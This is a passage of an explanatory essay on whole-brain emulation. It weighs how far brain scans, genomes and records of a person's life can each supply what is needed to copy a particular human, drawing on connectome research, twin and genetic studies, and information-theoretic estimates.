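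The fly model would probably lose memories even with perfect synapse counts. It gives every synapse the same basic strength, so if experience had made one synapse stronger without adding others, the model wouldn't include that change. It can't form new memories either, because its connections never change. Even a generic emulation has to be able to learn, so this model falls short of a generic fly too.

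The male map shows how much a small difference in wiring might matter. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are either absent from females or take a different form in them. Because these neurons have many connections, 12% of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently. The differences are concentrated in regions involved in decisions, where they direct the same sensory information into different behaviour. A model could therefore get most of the wiring right and still make the wrong choices. Even a generic model has to be male or female, because there is no sexless fly to emulate.

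Researchers could test whether a scan captures what is individual about a fly. Flies have stable habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, that differ even between genetically identical flies. A team could measure the habits of two flies, scan both, and build two models that differ only in their wiring. If each model had the habits of its own fly, the scans would have captured something individual. Nobody seems to have done this with a whole-brain model. On present evidence, the fly models reproduce a few behaviors common to flies in general.

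An emulation of one person would also have to use data from other brains. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Researchers can measure living neurons in tissue removed in surgery, but this gives typical values for each kind of cell, not the values for every cell in one person's brain. Using typical values may do little harm if memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, as most of the neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey believed. The scan would then need to measure the strength of each synapse as well as its position.

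### What a human scan would cost

The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, and recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100. At the zebrafish price, a human brain would cost

86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

The images would also need about 2.4 zettabytes of storage, or 2.4 billion terabytes. This assumes a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction, which gives 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes at two bytes each. Depending on the brain's size, the total would be about 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

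Larval zebrafish are a favourable case because their neurons are packed into so little tissue. A larva has 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, or 800 cubic micrometres per neuron, compared with about 14,000 in humans. Scanning a human brain would therefore require slicing and photographing about 17 times as much tissue per neuron, and if the whole cost rose in proportion, it would be about $150 trillion. Human neurons are also harder to trace because they have more complicated shapes and some of their fibres are very long. If the software joins two fibres by mistake, it can assign a large set of connections to the wrong cell.

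Proofreading a whole human brain by hand is impossible. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years.

Improvements in tracing give good reason to expect the price to fall. The latest software makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier software. E11 Bio, a research organisation, has also found a way to label neurons so that software can match up broken pieces. Viruses make each cell produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins, which allows 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible labels. Tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single label. But the method requires researchers to alter living cells, which is routine in mice, whereas a person would have to undergo gene delivery throughout the brain before dying.

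Expansion microscopy could reduce the cost of the microscopes. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads the synapses far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. The method can also show which proteins are present, which would reveal some of the cell properties that electron microscopes miss. But it is still slow. One team took 6.5 hours to image a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain, and finishing in ten years would take 89,000 microscopes. An estimated 30,000 electron microscopes could finish in the same time.

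Storage looks more manageable, because one compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing. That could reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes.

Even so, a $1 billion scan would require a price of about one cent per neuron, 8,600 times cheaper than the zebrafish work. The fall from $16,500 to $100 per neuron was a factor of 165 and took roughly forty years. Better AI could speed up the tracing a great deal, but someone would still have to build and run the machines that cut and photograph the tissue.

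A generic emulation might not need a complete scan, since engineers could generate most of its wiring from rules worked out on small samples of many brains. The Blue Brain Project did something similar for part of a rat's cortex, placing 4.2 million neurons and connecting them where their branches came close together. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is "realistically connected in the statistical sense" without anyone having mapped the real circuits. The model's activity resembled recordings from animals, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. No one has yet generated a whole brain this way that produces normal animal behaviour. The method could still work for a generic emulation, but not for emulating a particular person, because samples from other people's brains can't supply that person's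 memories.

### When each kind of copy might arrive

Researchers will probably emulate a mouse brain before a human one. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2% to 3% of the total. Mapping all of it in five years would take 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. At $100 per neuron, the map would cost about $7 billion, comparable to other very large scientific projects. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to lead to massive investment in human ones.

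Besides money, researchers need to learn how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies, finding rules that connect them, and applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody yet knows whether rules from small animals will apply to people.

In 2023 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, presented a much faster plan, which he thought might produce human uploads before 2040 if funding were unlimited. He and several others discussed it on the forum LessWrong in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The date looks very optimistic in 2026 because, with just over thirteen years left, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain or emulated a fly that can learn. Unlimited funding could buy tens of thousands of microscopes, but it couldn't guarantee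 that researchers would find the rules linking structure to behaviour in time.

A generic human emulation will probably arrive before an individual one, or at least no later, because it needs less detail. The generic kind could be decades ahead if scanning remains the main obstacle, but the two might arrive close together if the main obstacle turns out to be the rules, since a good enough scan of one person could then serve for either. The neuroscientists' median guess of around 2125 for the first human emulation may well be too pessimistic, especially if AI takes over much of the research, but nothing achieved so far suggests that either kind is close.

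One advantage of emulating a particular person is that the scan can be delayed. Chemically preserved tissue lasts, so a person could in principle have their brain preserved now and scanned when the price has fallen. This would work only if today's preservation methods keep whatever details turn out to matter.

### Modelling people while they are alive

According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford announced its Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The team plans to train an AI model on brain imaging instead of slicing brains, and to collect about 14,000 hours of it from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of 140 hours each. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, which runs the project, hopes to predict brain activity and speed up the development of treatments.

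The "digital twin" would be a simulation rather than a copy of somebody. The scanners will measure blood oxygen and magnetic fields. Blood oxygen changes slowly and reflects the combined activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Magnetic fields change quickly but are even harder to trace to a precise location. Neither measurement shows individual synapses. The model might learn how one participant's brain typically responds to a film or a task, and how those responses differ from other participants'. It could not directly capture a memory that never affected the recordings.

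Earlier work on mice suggests that the approach can succeed within limits. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts responses to new kinds of images. It quotes the senior researcher, Andreas Tolias, as expecting digital twins "of at least parts of the human brain". But the model was trained on recordings of individual neurons, which researchers can't make on a comparable scale in people. The Transmitter reports remaining doubts about whether the human project is feasible and how useful it would be to science.

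### Would emulation research speed up AI first?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised an objection to pursuing emulations for AI safety. Long before anyone can copy a whole person, researchers may learn enough about the brain to build better AI, which could use some of the brain's methods without having human motives. Funding emulation research might then bring forward the systems that emulations were supposed to make safer.

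Nexithon Technologies makes a commercial argument for the same conclusion. It argues that because Eon's fly moved about without any training on fly behaviour, a wiring map might give AI companies useful structure that would otherwise require expensive training. Research on vision provides some evidence for this. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network using the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The network developed several known properties of real fly neurons, and its success depended heavily on having the correct connections.

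These results are modest, however. Detecting motion and extending a feeding tube are far simpler than the abilities that make AI valuable or dangerous, and engineers can already build motion detectors without studying flies. Maps of larger brains might offer more, but only if AI developers could learn something from them that they had not already found by other means.

The objection is also weaker now because developers have built capable AI before anyone has emulated a mammal's brain, and they didn't need a brain map to do it. Emulation research could still contribute to later AI systems, for example by showing how a brain does so much with so little energy, so some risk remains. But at present, most of the help goes from AI to emulation research, where AI traces neurons that people once traced by hand.

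The same order of events makes emulation less useful for specifying values. An emulated human, whether generic or individual, can't supply values for the AI systems that companies are already building. It could supply them for later systems only if AI development slowed down or AI made scanning and modelling much faster. In the second case, people would have to trust AI systems to build the emulation correctly before it could help them decide what those systems should value.

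## What a genome can supply

A genome contains rules for growing a brain, not a plan of its owner's brain, and the same rules can produce many different brains. Builders therefore can't use a genome in place of a scan.

### Rules for growing a brain

Some stretches of DNA specify proteins. Others are binding sites that control when and where a cell makes each protein, so cells with the same DNA can become different types, such as skin cells or various kinds of neuron. Growing neurons send out fibres that follow chemical signals towards their targets. *Constructive connectomics* describes a model in which the cells' family tree helps guide these fibres. Cells with a recent common ancestor have similar gene activity, so the growing tissue contains gradients that the fibres can follow. Rules of this kind can specify the brain's regions, the main pathways between them and the rough pattern of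 local wiring.

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a generative model rather than the popular blueprint, because parts of the genome don't correspond one by one to parts of the finished body. An example of a generative model is a program that learns from pictures of horses and then draws new ones. In the comparison, evolution does the learning, the genome holds the compressed result, and the growing embryo turns it into a new animal. Such a program reliably draws a horse, but it isn't meant to reproduce any particular horse from the pictures.

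A genome can also supply behaviour. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) describes two related species of deer mice that dig different burrows. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. More often, though, the genome supplies an ability whose content comes from experience. Young rats have neurons that respond to particular places as soon as they first explore outside the nest, but those places depend on where the rats go. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but have to learn whose faces they are. A builder could infer from a woman's genome that she could recognise faces, but not that she would recognise her sister.

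### The genomic bottleneck

Zador argues that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion units, each one of four chemicals, so each unit carries two bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which Zador rounds up to a gigabyte. People have two copies, one from each parent, which gives the 1.5 gigabytes that Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, uses in *How many persons can there be* (2012).

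For the wiring, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list needs

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Zador concludes that the human genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small to specify every connection in the brain, though his own figures give a slightly smaller ratio of about 460,000. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone. The worm's genome is large enough. It holds about 200 million bits, and a table showing whether each of the worm's 302 neurons connects to each of the others needs only about 91,000. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

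The size comparison proves little by itself, because a short program can produce a very long output. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. A reader commenting on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* points out that a program of a few gigabytes can determine far more data than that, provided the data follow from the program's rules. The human genome is too small to list arbitrary connections one at a time, but its rules could in principle determine every synapse, and experiments would have to show whether they do.

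Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a small set of rules can specify a much larger neural network that performs a task before any training of its own. They first trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. They then trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to act as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and gave the strength of the connection between them. A large network built entirely from these outputs recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own. A network built from an even smaller genome, about a thousandth of its size, recognised 79%.

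But this success depended on repeatedly training the large network and then adjusting the small one to match what it had learned. A person's experiences don't rewrite their DNA in this way, although natural selection can gradually build up abilities that helped many generations of their ancestors. The inherited skill was also narrow. When the team used the digit genome to start a network that had to recognise clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections.

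Most of a genome isn't specific to its owner. Sandberg estimates that about 20 megabytes, or 1.6 × 10⁸ bits, separate one person from a reference genome. Gwern's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* lists about five million small variants and 2,500 larger ones, which one method stores in 125 megabytes and better methods might store in a few megabytes. On Sandberg's figures, the individual part is 20 of 1,500 megabytes, or 1.3%. Spread over 10¹⁵ synapses, that is one bit for every six million synapses. A genome is therefore a much better guide to building a human brain in general than to building one person's.

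### Identical twins

Identical twins show what a perfect reading of the genome would achieve. They start with the same DNA, apart from a few mutations that arise later, so any method that uses only DNA must give the same result for both. At best, it would produce something like another twin rather than a copy of either one.

Twins also show how different people with the same genome can be. According to *Missing compared to what?*, Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications in 2015, covering 14.5 million pairs of twins and almost 18,000 physical and mental traits. Studies like these compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' scores have a correlation of r(I) and fraternal twins' scores have a correlation of r(F), the simplest estimates are:

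share due to genes = 2 × (r(I) − r(F))

share due to the home and other shared surroundings = 2 × r(F) − r(I)

Across all the traits, genes accounted on average for 49% of the variation between people and shared surroundings for 17%. The other 34% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ. Researchers call it "non-shared environment", but as *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains, it also includes new mutations, chance events in development and errors of measurement. The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins'. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, the method overestimates the influence of genes.

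On these averages, identical twins' scores correlate at 0.49 + 0.17 = 0.66. The typical difference between them is then √(1 − 0.66), or 58%, of the typical difference between two strangers. Measurement error inflates this figure, but even so, people who share both a genome and a home are far from being copies of each other. These scores also cover only traits, and one twin has none of the other's memories, even if they remember many of the same events.

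Laboratory animals allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can control their surroundings. Mitchell and Cheney note that genetically identical animals still develop differently in effectively identical conditions. Genetically identical flies, for example, differ in their turning habits. The two sides of the FlyWire fly's brain had the same genome and the same life, yet their weaker connections often differ, even if measurement error explains some of the mismatch. The fly's genome therefore seems to determine the main wiring and leave much of the rest to chance. If so, the human genome is unlikely to fix every synapse.

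### What heritability measures

It is tempting to read a heritability of 49% as meaning that half of a person is in their DNA, so that a life record would only have to supply the other half. But heritability is a share of the differences between people:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences / total variation

Heritability doesn't measure how much of a brain's contents come from genes. Nearly everyone grows two eyes because of their genes, yet the heritability of having two eyes is close to zero, because most people who lack an eye lost it through injury or disease. In a village where every child learns only Hungarian, there is no difference in language for genes to explain. Yet each villager's brain holds many thousands of Hungarian words, none of which came from DNA.

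The same applies to attitudes. If religiousness were 50% heritable, identical twins would tend to be similarly devout, but a builder still couldn't learn from a woman's genome whether she was a Catholic or a Hindu, or what she prayed for. Gwern argues that because small genetic differences account for so much of the variation between people, individuals may be simpler to describe than we would expect from their synapse counts. This argument is reasonable for people's scores on traits but much weaker for their memories and particular beliefs.

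### Predicting personality from DNA

In practice, nobody can predict personality from a person's genome as well as from their identical twin. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (*Nature*, September 2026) is the largest study of DNA and personality. It covered between 611,037 and 1.14 million people, depending on the trait, and found 1,260 variants linked to at least one of the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). Common variants together account for 4.8% to 9.3% of the variation in each trait.

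Those percentages are roughly what a simple score that adds up the effects of common variants could reach with unlimited data. Existing scores explain less. In the 2025 version of the study, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues tested such scores on people in five other groups. The scores explained 1.0% of the variation in agreeableness and 3.6% in extraversion, with the other traits in between. Many variants contribute, each with a tiny effect. A typical variant among those most clearly linked to extraversion would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th.

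Prediction is better for intelligence. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4% of the variation in a test of reasoning. Even this leaves a lot of uncertainty. A score that explains a fraction R² of the variation reduces the typical error in guessing someone's result by a fraction 1 − √(1 − R²), which is about 9% in this case.

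| Information about the person | Variation explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| DNA score for agreeableness | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| DNA score for extraversion | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| All effects of common variants on extraversion | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| DNA score for reasoning | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| All genetic effects on an average trait, by twin estimates | 49% | 29% |

Agreeableness, which includes compassion and trust, is the trait in the table closest to moral values, and DNA predicts it worst. Evidence on political attitudes is also modest. The sibling with the higher DNA score for intelligence tends to be somewhat more liberal, but this gives little idea of what either sibling would think about a particular law.

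According to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality*, twin studies put the heritability of personality at about 50%, which is several times what common variants explain. Michel Nivard, who worked on the personality study, suggested two reasons for the gap: studies of common variants miss rare ones, and twins may rate themselves as more alike than they are. Reading whole genomes helps with the first problem. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used whole genomes from 347,630 people. According to Dea Clark of the University of Queensland, genes explained about 30% of the differences between them on average, ranging from 12% for fertility to 74% for height. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing* reports that people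 on each side of the dispute over twin studies think this result settles it in their favor.

The dispute has limited bearing on copying a person, because even the twin estimates leave most of an individual's personality unexplained. Nivard has little interest in predicting personality from DNA. Smithsonian magazine's *Part of Your Personality Is Encoded in Your Genes* quotes him as saying, "if I want to know personality, I would just measure it." A builder with access to a living person should do the same. A genome would be more useful for somebody who had died without leaving test results, but it would only slightly improve a guess about their personality.

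### Are values in the genome?

A genome might still be a source of human values in general, even if it reveals little about one person's. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it can't contain most of them directly. His first example is the fear of death. People learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it are probably different in each brain. The genome can connect a preset circuit only to neurons whose position is predictable, so it can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. It can specify one that responds to a cute face, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place.

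Turner doubts that learned concepts end up in similar enough places in everyone's brain for an innate circuit to connect to them. He argues that people blind from birth use their brains' visual areas very differently, which should disrupt any such circuit, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. He first put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

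Several readers thought the genome had ways around the problem. One pointed to newly hatched chicks, which follow the first large moving thing they see. This is usually a parent, which the chick then learns to recognise in detail. The innate circuit needs only a crude cue to attach a drive to the right learned concept. As one would expect with such a crude cue, chicks sometimes attach themselves to a human or a glider instead. Turner answered that imprinting relies on things an animal can see directly, and that nobody had described a similar cue for an abstract idea such as being cheated.

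Another reader argued that evolution had built systems for hunger, danger and mating long before it built the cortex. On this view, the cortex learns partly by predicting the state of the body, so its ideas become tied to the older systems as they form. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, sets off an old fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that this process gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The reader's example shows that such thoughts can produce fear, but people could also acquire that fear by learning that weapons hurt.

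Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that the same reasoning would prevent genes from building a spine or a retina, since the genome has no access to those either. He also cited the heritability of values. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, replied that the ideas concern how genes influence values, not whether they do. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. This answers the heritability point well. The spine comparison misses Turner's argument, because a spine develops in a predictable position regardless of what the person learns.

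Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's drives, explains in the comments on *The heritability of human values* how genes could influence an opinion without containing it. He thinks of the genome as setting a reward function, an innate rule that makes some experiences and thoughts feel good and others bad. The rest of the brain learns from these signals. In his example, Alice has an innate reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She isn't an authoritarian as a sheltered child because she never hears such ideas, but when she meets the arguments as an adult, they appeal to her. This would help explain why the heritability of many traits rises with age, as people have more chances to find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function would have this effect.

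He guesses that fully describing the innate reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Genes for taste may contribute to a man's liking for chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty may contribute to his liking for a particular river, but there is no gene for liking his neighbour Dani.

Turner's critics may be right that some innate drives attach to quite abstract ideas, but even then a genome contains at most the starting point for a person's values. Someone who decoded it perfectly might learn why humans tend to enjoy company and dislike pain, but would still have to find out, for instance by growing a person from the genome, what people come to want after years of living with others.

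### Growing an emulation from infancy

In *A Tip For The Surivial Of Humanity* (2013), the software engineer Robert O'Callahan compared three ways to build a machine that behaves like a human brain: copy an adult's brain, start with an infant-like brain and let it learn as children do, or design something that works differently from a brain. He thought copying an adult was by far the safest, because the builders could choose a kind person and would know roughly what they were getting. He ranked raising an infant-like brain second. It would probably produce something fairly human, but it would be hard to predict what sort of person, partly because the child would grow up in such strange surroundings.

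To do this from a genome, the builders would need:

- **A model of embryonic growth.** The DNA sequence isn't enough to start from. Mitchell and Cheney point out that a fertilised egg's DNA comes in packaging that leaves some binding sites open and others closed, and that cells keep changing which genes are active as the embryo grows. Physics and chemistry also do much of the shaping, so the software would have to reproduce them, along with the conditions in the womb.
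- **A body.** Babies learn by moving and touching things, and drives such as hunger depend on signals from the body. A virtual body would have to send the right ones.
- **Carers.** Somebody would have to talk to the child, comfort it and teach it for years.
- **Time.** At the speed of Lu and colleagues' human-sized network, an eighteen-year childhood would take about 1,200 to 2,100 years. Faster computers could fix this, but a child running at ten times normal speed would find human carers ten times too slow, and might need carers who were emulations too.

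Nobody appears to have grown a working nervous system in software from a genome, even for the worm. Builders could scan a newborn's brain instead of simulating the embryo, but then a genome alone would not be enough. O'Callahan suspected that copying an adult might be a lot harder than starting from infancy. An infant emulation may need less data, since it needs no record of an adult's memories. But it needs a model that can learn correctly for many years, and a small error in how synapses change could ruin the upbringing. The whole-brain fly model can't learn. Failed attempts would also be a serious moral problem if the emulations were conscious, because each one would be a damaged child.

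Growing up in a virtual nursery could plausibly shape a child's eyesight as well as its opinions and character. One reader of Turner's essay quotes a comparison of 16 societies, published in 1966, that used an optical illusion in which two equal lines seem to differ in length. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. One proposed explanation is that people who grow up among square corners learn to see differently, though other differences between the groups may have contributed.

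If everything worked, the result would be a new person, and therefore a generic emulation rather than an individual one. If the builders used the genome of a woman who had died, for example, the child would be like her twin, born decades later into a different family. It might look like her and share some of her temperament, but it would remember its own childhood rather than hers.

The builders could try to do better by copying her upbringing, with the same language, the same school and actors in place of her parents. But identical twins who grow up together share much of this and still become different people. The builders could also run many childhoods with different accidents of development and keep the result most like her. If only 100 yes-or-no accidents mattered, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations to try. They would also need records of her life to recognise her.

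## What a record of a life can supply

A record of a woman's life can hold much that her genome lacks, such as her friends' names, her opinions and the stories she tells about her childhood. In *How many persons can there be*, Sandberg calculated that collecting enough information to rebuild a person would take tens of thousands of years. Gwern argues in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* that people are far simpler than their brains look, so good records might supply much of what is needed. The estimates behind these two views differ by a factor of more than ten million.

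### Counting possible brains

Sandberg assumes the builders have unlimited computing power, so only a lack of information can stop them. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂(N) bits of information.

Personality scores take very few bits to record. If tests could measure each of the Big Five traits in steps of 1%, there would be 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, possible results, and about 33 bits would specify one. Thirty-three bits are also enough to give each of the eight billion people alive a different number, but that number would not describe them. Sandberg points out that someone could share his scores and still have different politics, culture and memories.

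He therefore counts brains:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which form 0.5 × 10²² pairs, and about 10¹⁵ synapses. There are roughly 10^(7 × 10¹⁵) ways to distribute the synapses among the pairs, so specifying one wiring takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ bits.
2. Small changes don't turn someone into a different person, and many brain diseases go unnoticed until tens of percent of the neurons in the affected area have died. Sandberg therefore treats brains that share 90% of their connections as the same person.
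3. To find how many brains count as one person, he changes 10% of the connections in every possible way. There are 10^(1.4 × 10¹⁴) ways to choose the connections and 10^(8.1 × 10¹⁴) ways to reconnect them, which multiply to 10^(9.5 × 10¹⁴).
4. Dividing the total number of wirings by this leaves about 10^(6 × 10¹⁵) distinguishable people. Picking out one of them takes 2 × 10¹⁶ bits.

Next he asks how fast a person gives out information. If somebody twitched all of their roughly 639 muscles ten times a second, an observer would get a few kilobits a second. Speech and writing supply far less. Sandberg allows 10 kilobits a second:

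2 × 10¹⁶ bits / 10,000 bits per second = 2 × 10¹² seconds, or 63,377 years

Collecting the data at one megabit a second would take 633 years. Finishing within an 80-year life would require about 8 megabits a second, day and night, and he thinks only a direct connection to the nervous system could supply data that quickly. Even these figures assume that every bit reveals something new about the person, but someone who has seen a man's nervous tic once learns little from seeing it again.

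Recording what goes into a person looks easier. Sandberg guesses that the senses deliver at most 200 megabits a second, or 5 × 10¹⁷ bits over 80 years. At that rate, a recording of everything a person saw, heard and felt would contain 25 times as many bits as he thinks are needed to describe the brain's wiring. Linde and Vanchurin (2009), in *How many universes are in the multiverse?*, estimate that a person can absorb only about 10¹⁶ bits in a lifetime.

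But they would be the wrong bits, because a recording of a concert doesn't show what the woman's ears and brain made of the music. Playing it to a different brain would probably produce a different experience. Two programs can receive the same input and store different things, and babies have different temperaments before they have experienced much. Sandberg concludes that what people say and do will always reveal more about their minds than a recording of their surroundings.

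### The case that people are simpler

Gwern instead asks how much more information it would take to specify a particular person if an average human brain had already been encoded. He thinks it would take much less than encoding the average brain did.

Part of his evidence is an estimate of human memory that Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research published in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory would improve the score. He often compared the results with those of people who had never seen the material, to correct for lucky guesses. Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent studying gave about two bits a second for every kind of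 material.

People also forget. If they learn r bits a second and lose a fraction λ of their store each second, then after t seconds they hold

M(t) = (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

With Landauer's central values of r = 2 and λ = 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits after 70 years of 16-hour days. His own total was 1.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 175 megabytes. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

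Gwern finds similarly small numbers elsewhere. Someone who reviewed flashcards for ten minutes a day over 80 years could memorise about 240,000, which Gwern estimates at no more than 240 megabytes. Everything an English speaker knows about the language might fit into 1.5 megabytes.

Some of his other figures contain slips:

- Typing at 100 words a minute for a whole waking life produces 22.4 gigabytes, which is 0.022 terabytes and not 0.22.
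- The rate at which people can memorise random digits gives a lifetime total of about 1 gigabyte. Gwern's 8.3 gigabytes should be gigabits.
- An hour's reading a day at 40 bits a second comes to about 525 megabytes over 80 years, and not 70.
- An IQ score measured in standard deviations has an entropy of 2.05 bits. His figure of 1.42 is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The errors run in both directions and are at most tenfold, so they don't affect a dispute about a factor of ten million.

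Gwern also argues that a few numbers can predict a lot about a person. Test scores for intelligence and personality would fit into a kilobyte, and they help to predict education and many other outcomes. Almost every fact about someone also correlates slightly with almost every other fact. He cites research in which software inferred people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" about as accurately as people who knew them did. Other research he cites found that much of the information in someone's tweets is already in the tweets of the accounts they interact with.

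Gwern also thinks the brain is less complex than its size suggests. Epilepsy patients typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain, and engineers can often shrink a trained neural network considerably without hurting its performance. Some human behaviour is random, and he sees no reason to reproduce the daily fluctuations in someone's test answers.

### How much could a record hold?

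Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of how quickly people take in and act on information, and found a typical rate of about 10 bits a second, which is a useful middle figure. A fast typist, for example, produces two words a second. English words average about five characters, and each character carries about one bit because readers can usually guess what comes next, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 a second. The rates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to 30–50 for recognising objects.

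Imagine a record that captured all of a woman's behaviour at this rate, for 16 hours a day over 50 years:

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 50 ≈ 10¹⁰ bits

| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores in steps of 1% | 33 |
| DNA differences from a reference genome | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Learned memory, by Landauer's estimate | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| Fifty years of behaviour at 10 bits a second | 10¹⁰ |
| Strengths of all the brain's synapses, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
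| Distinguishable wirings, by Sandberg's estimate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sensory input over 80 years, by Sandberg's estimate | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

The record would hold about seven times as much information as Landauer's estimate for memory, but about one two-millionth of Sandberg's estimate for the brain. At 10 bits a second, his figure of 63,377 years would become 63 million years. The dispute therefore depends mostly on which estimate is the right measure of a person.

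The figure of 10 bits a second is controversial. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They think movement control accounts for most of the information a human handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Sensors on a woman's body could therefore collect much more than 10 bits a second. Most of the extra data would describe how she keeps her balance, which would help in copying her walk but would reveal little about her past or her values.

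Zheng and Meister count only differences that affect the task, so pressing a different key adds information but pressing the same key harder does not. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that these measurements don't show whether people have a faster internal stream of plans and ideas that never reaches their behaviour. If people do have such a stream, even a perfect record of behaviour would miss most of it.

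Real records are much smaller than the imaginary one. A woman who wrote 2,000 words a day for 50 years would be unusually prolific, yet at five bits a word she would leave only 1.8 × 10⁸ bits. That is about an eighth of what Landauer estimates a person remembers.

### Which number measures a person?

Sandberg's figure is almost certainly too high, because it treats all wirings as equally likely. Each letter of an English text would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely, but it carries about one because the surrounding text makes it easier to predict. Development and learning make brains predictable too. Sandberg's count includes wirings that no embryo could grow and others that would leave a person unable to see or breathe.

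Excluding impossible wirings doesn't necessarily bring the total close to Landauer's, though. If each neuron could connect to only 100,000 others, instead of to any neuron in the brain, specifying the wiring would still take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits.

Relaxing the 90% rule doesn't help enough either. There is some reason to relax it, because people may be able to lose most of their connections and stay the same. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, notes that the brain replaces most of the spines in the hippocampus (tiny bumps where many synapses form) every two weeks, although memories can last much longer. New spines may simply reconnect the same neurons, or the memories may move to other regions. Cook prefers a more radical explanation, that gene activity inside the cell stores long-term memories. Even if brains that share only half of their connections count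 as one person, Sandberg's method still gives 10¹⁶ bits, and lowering the requirement to 1% gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴.

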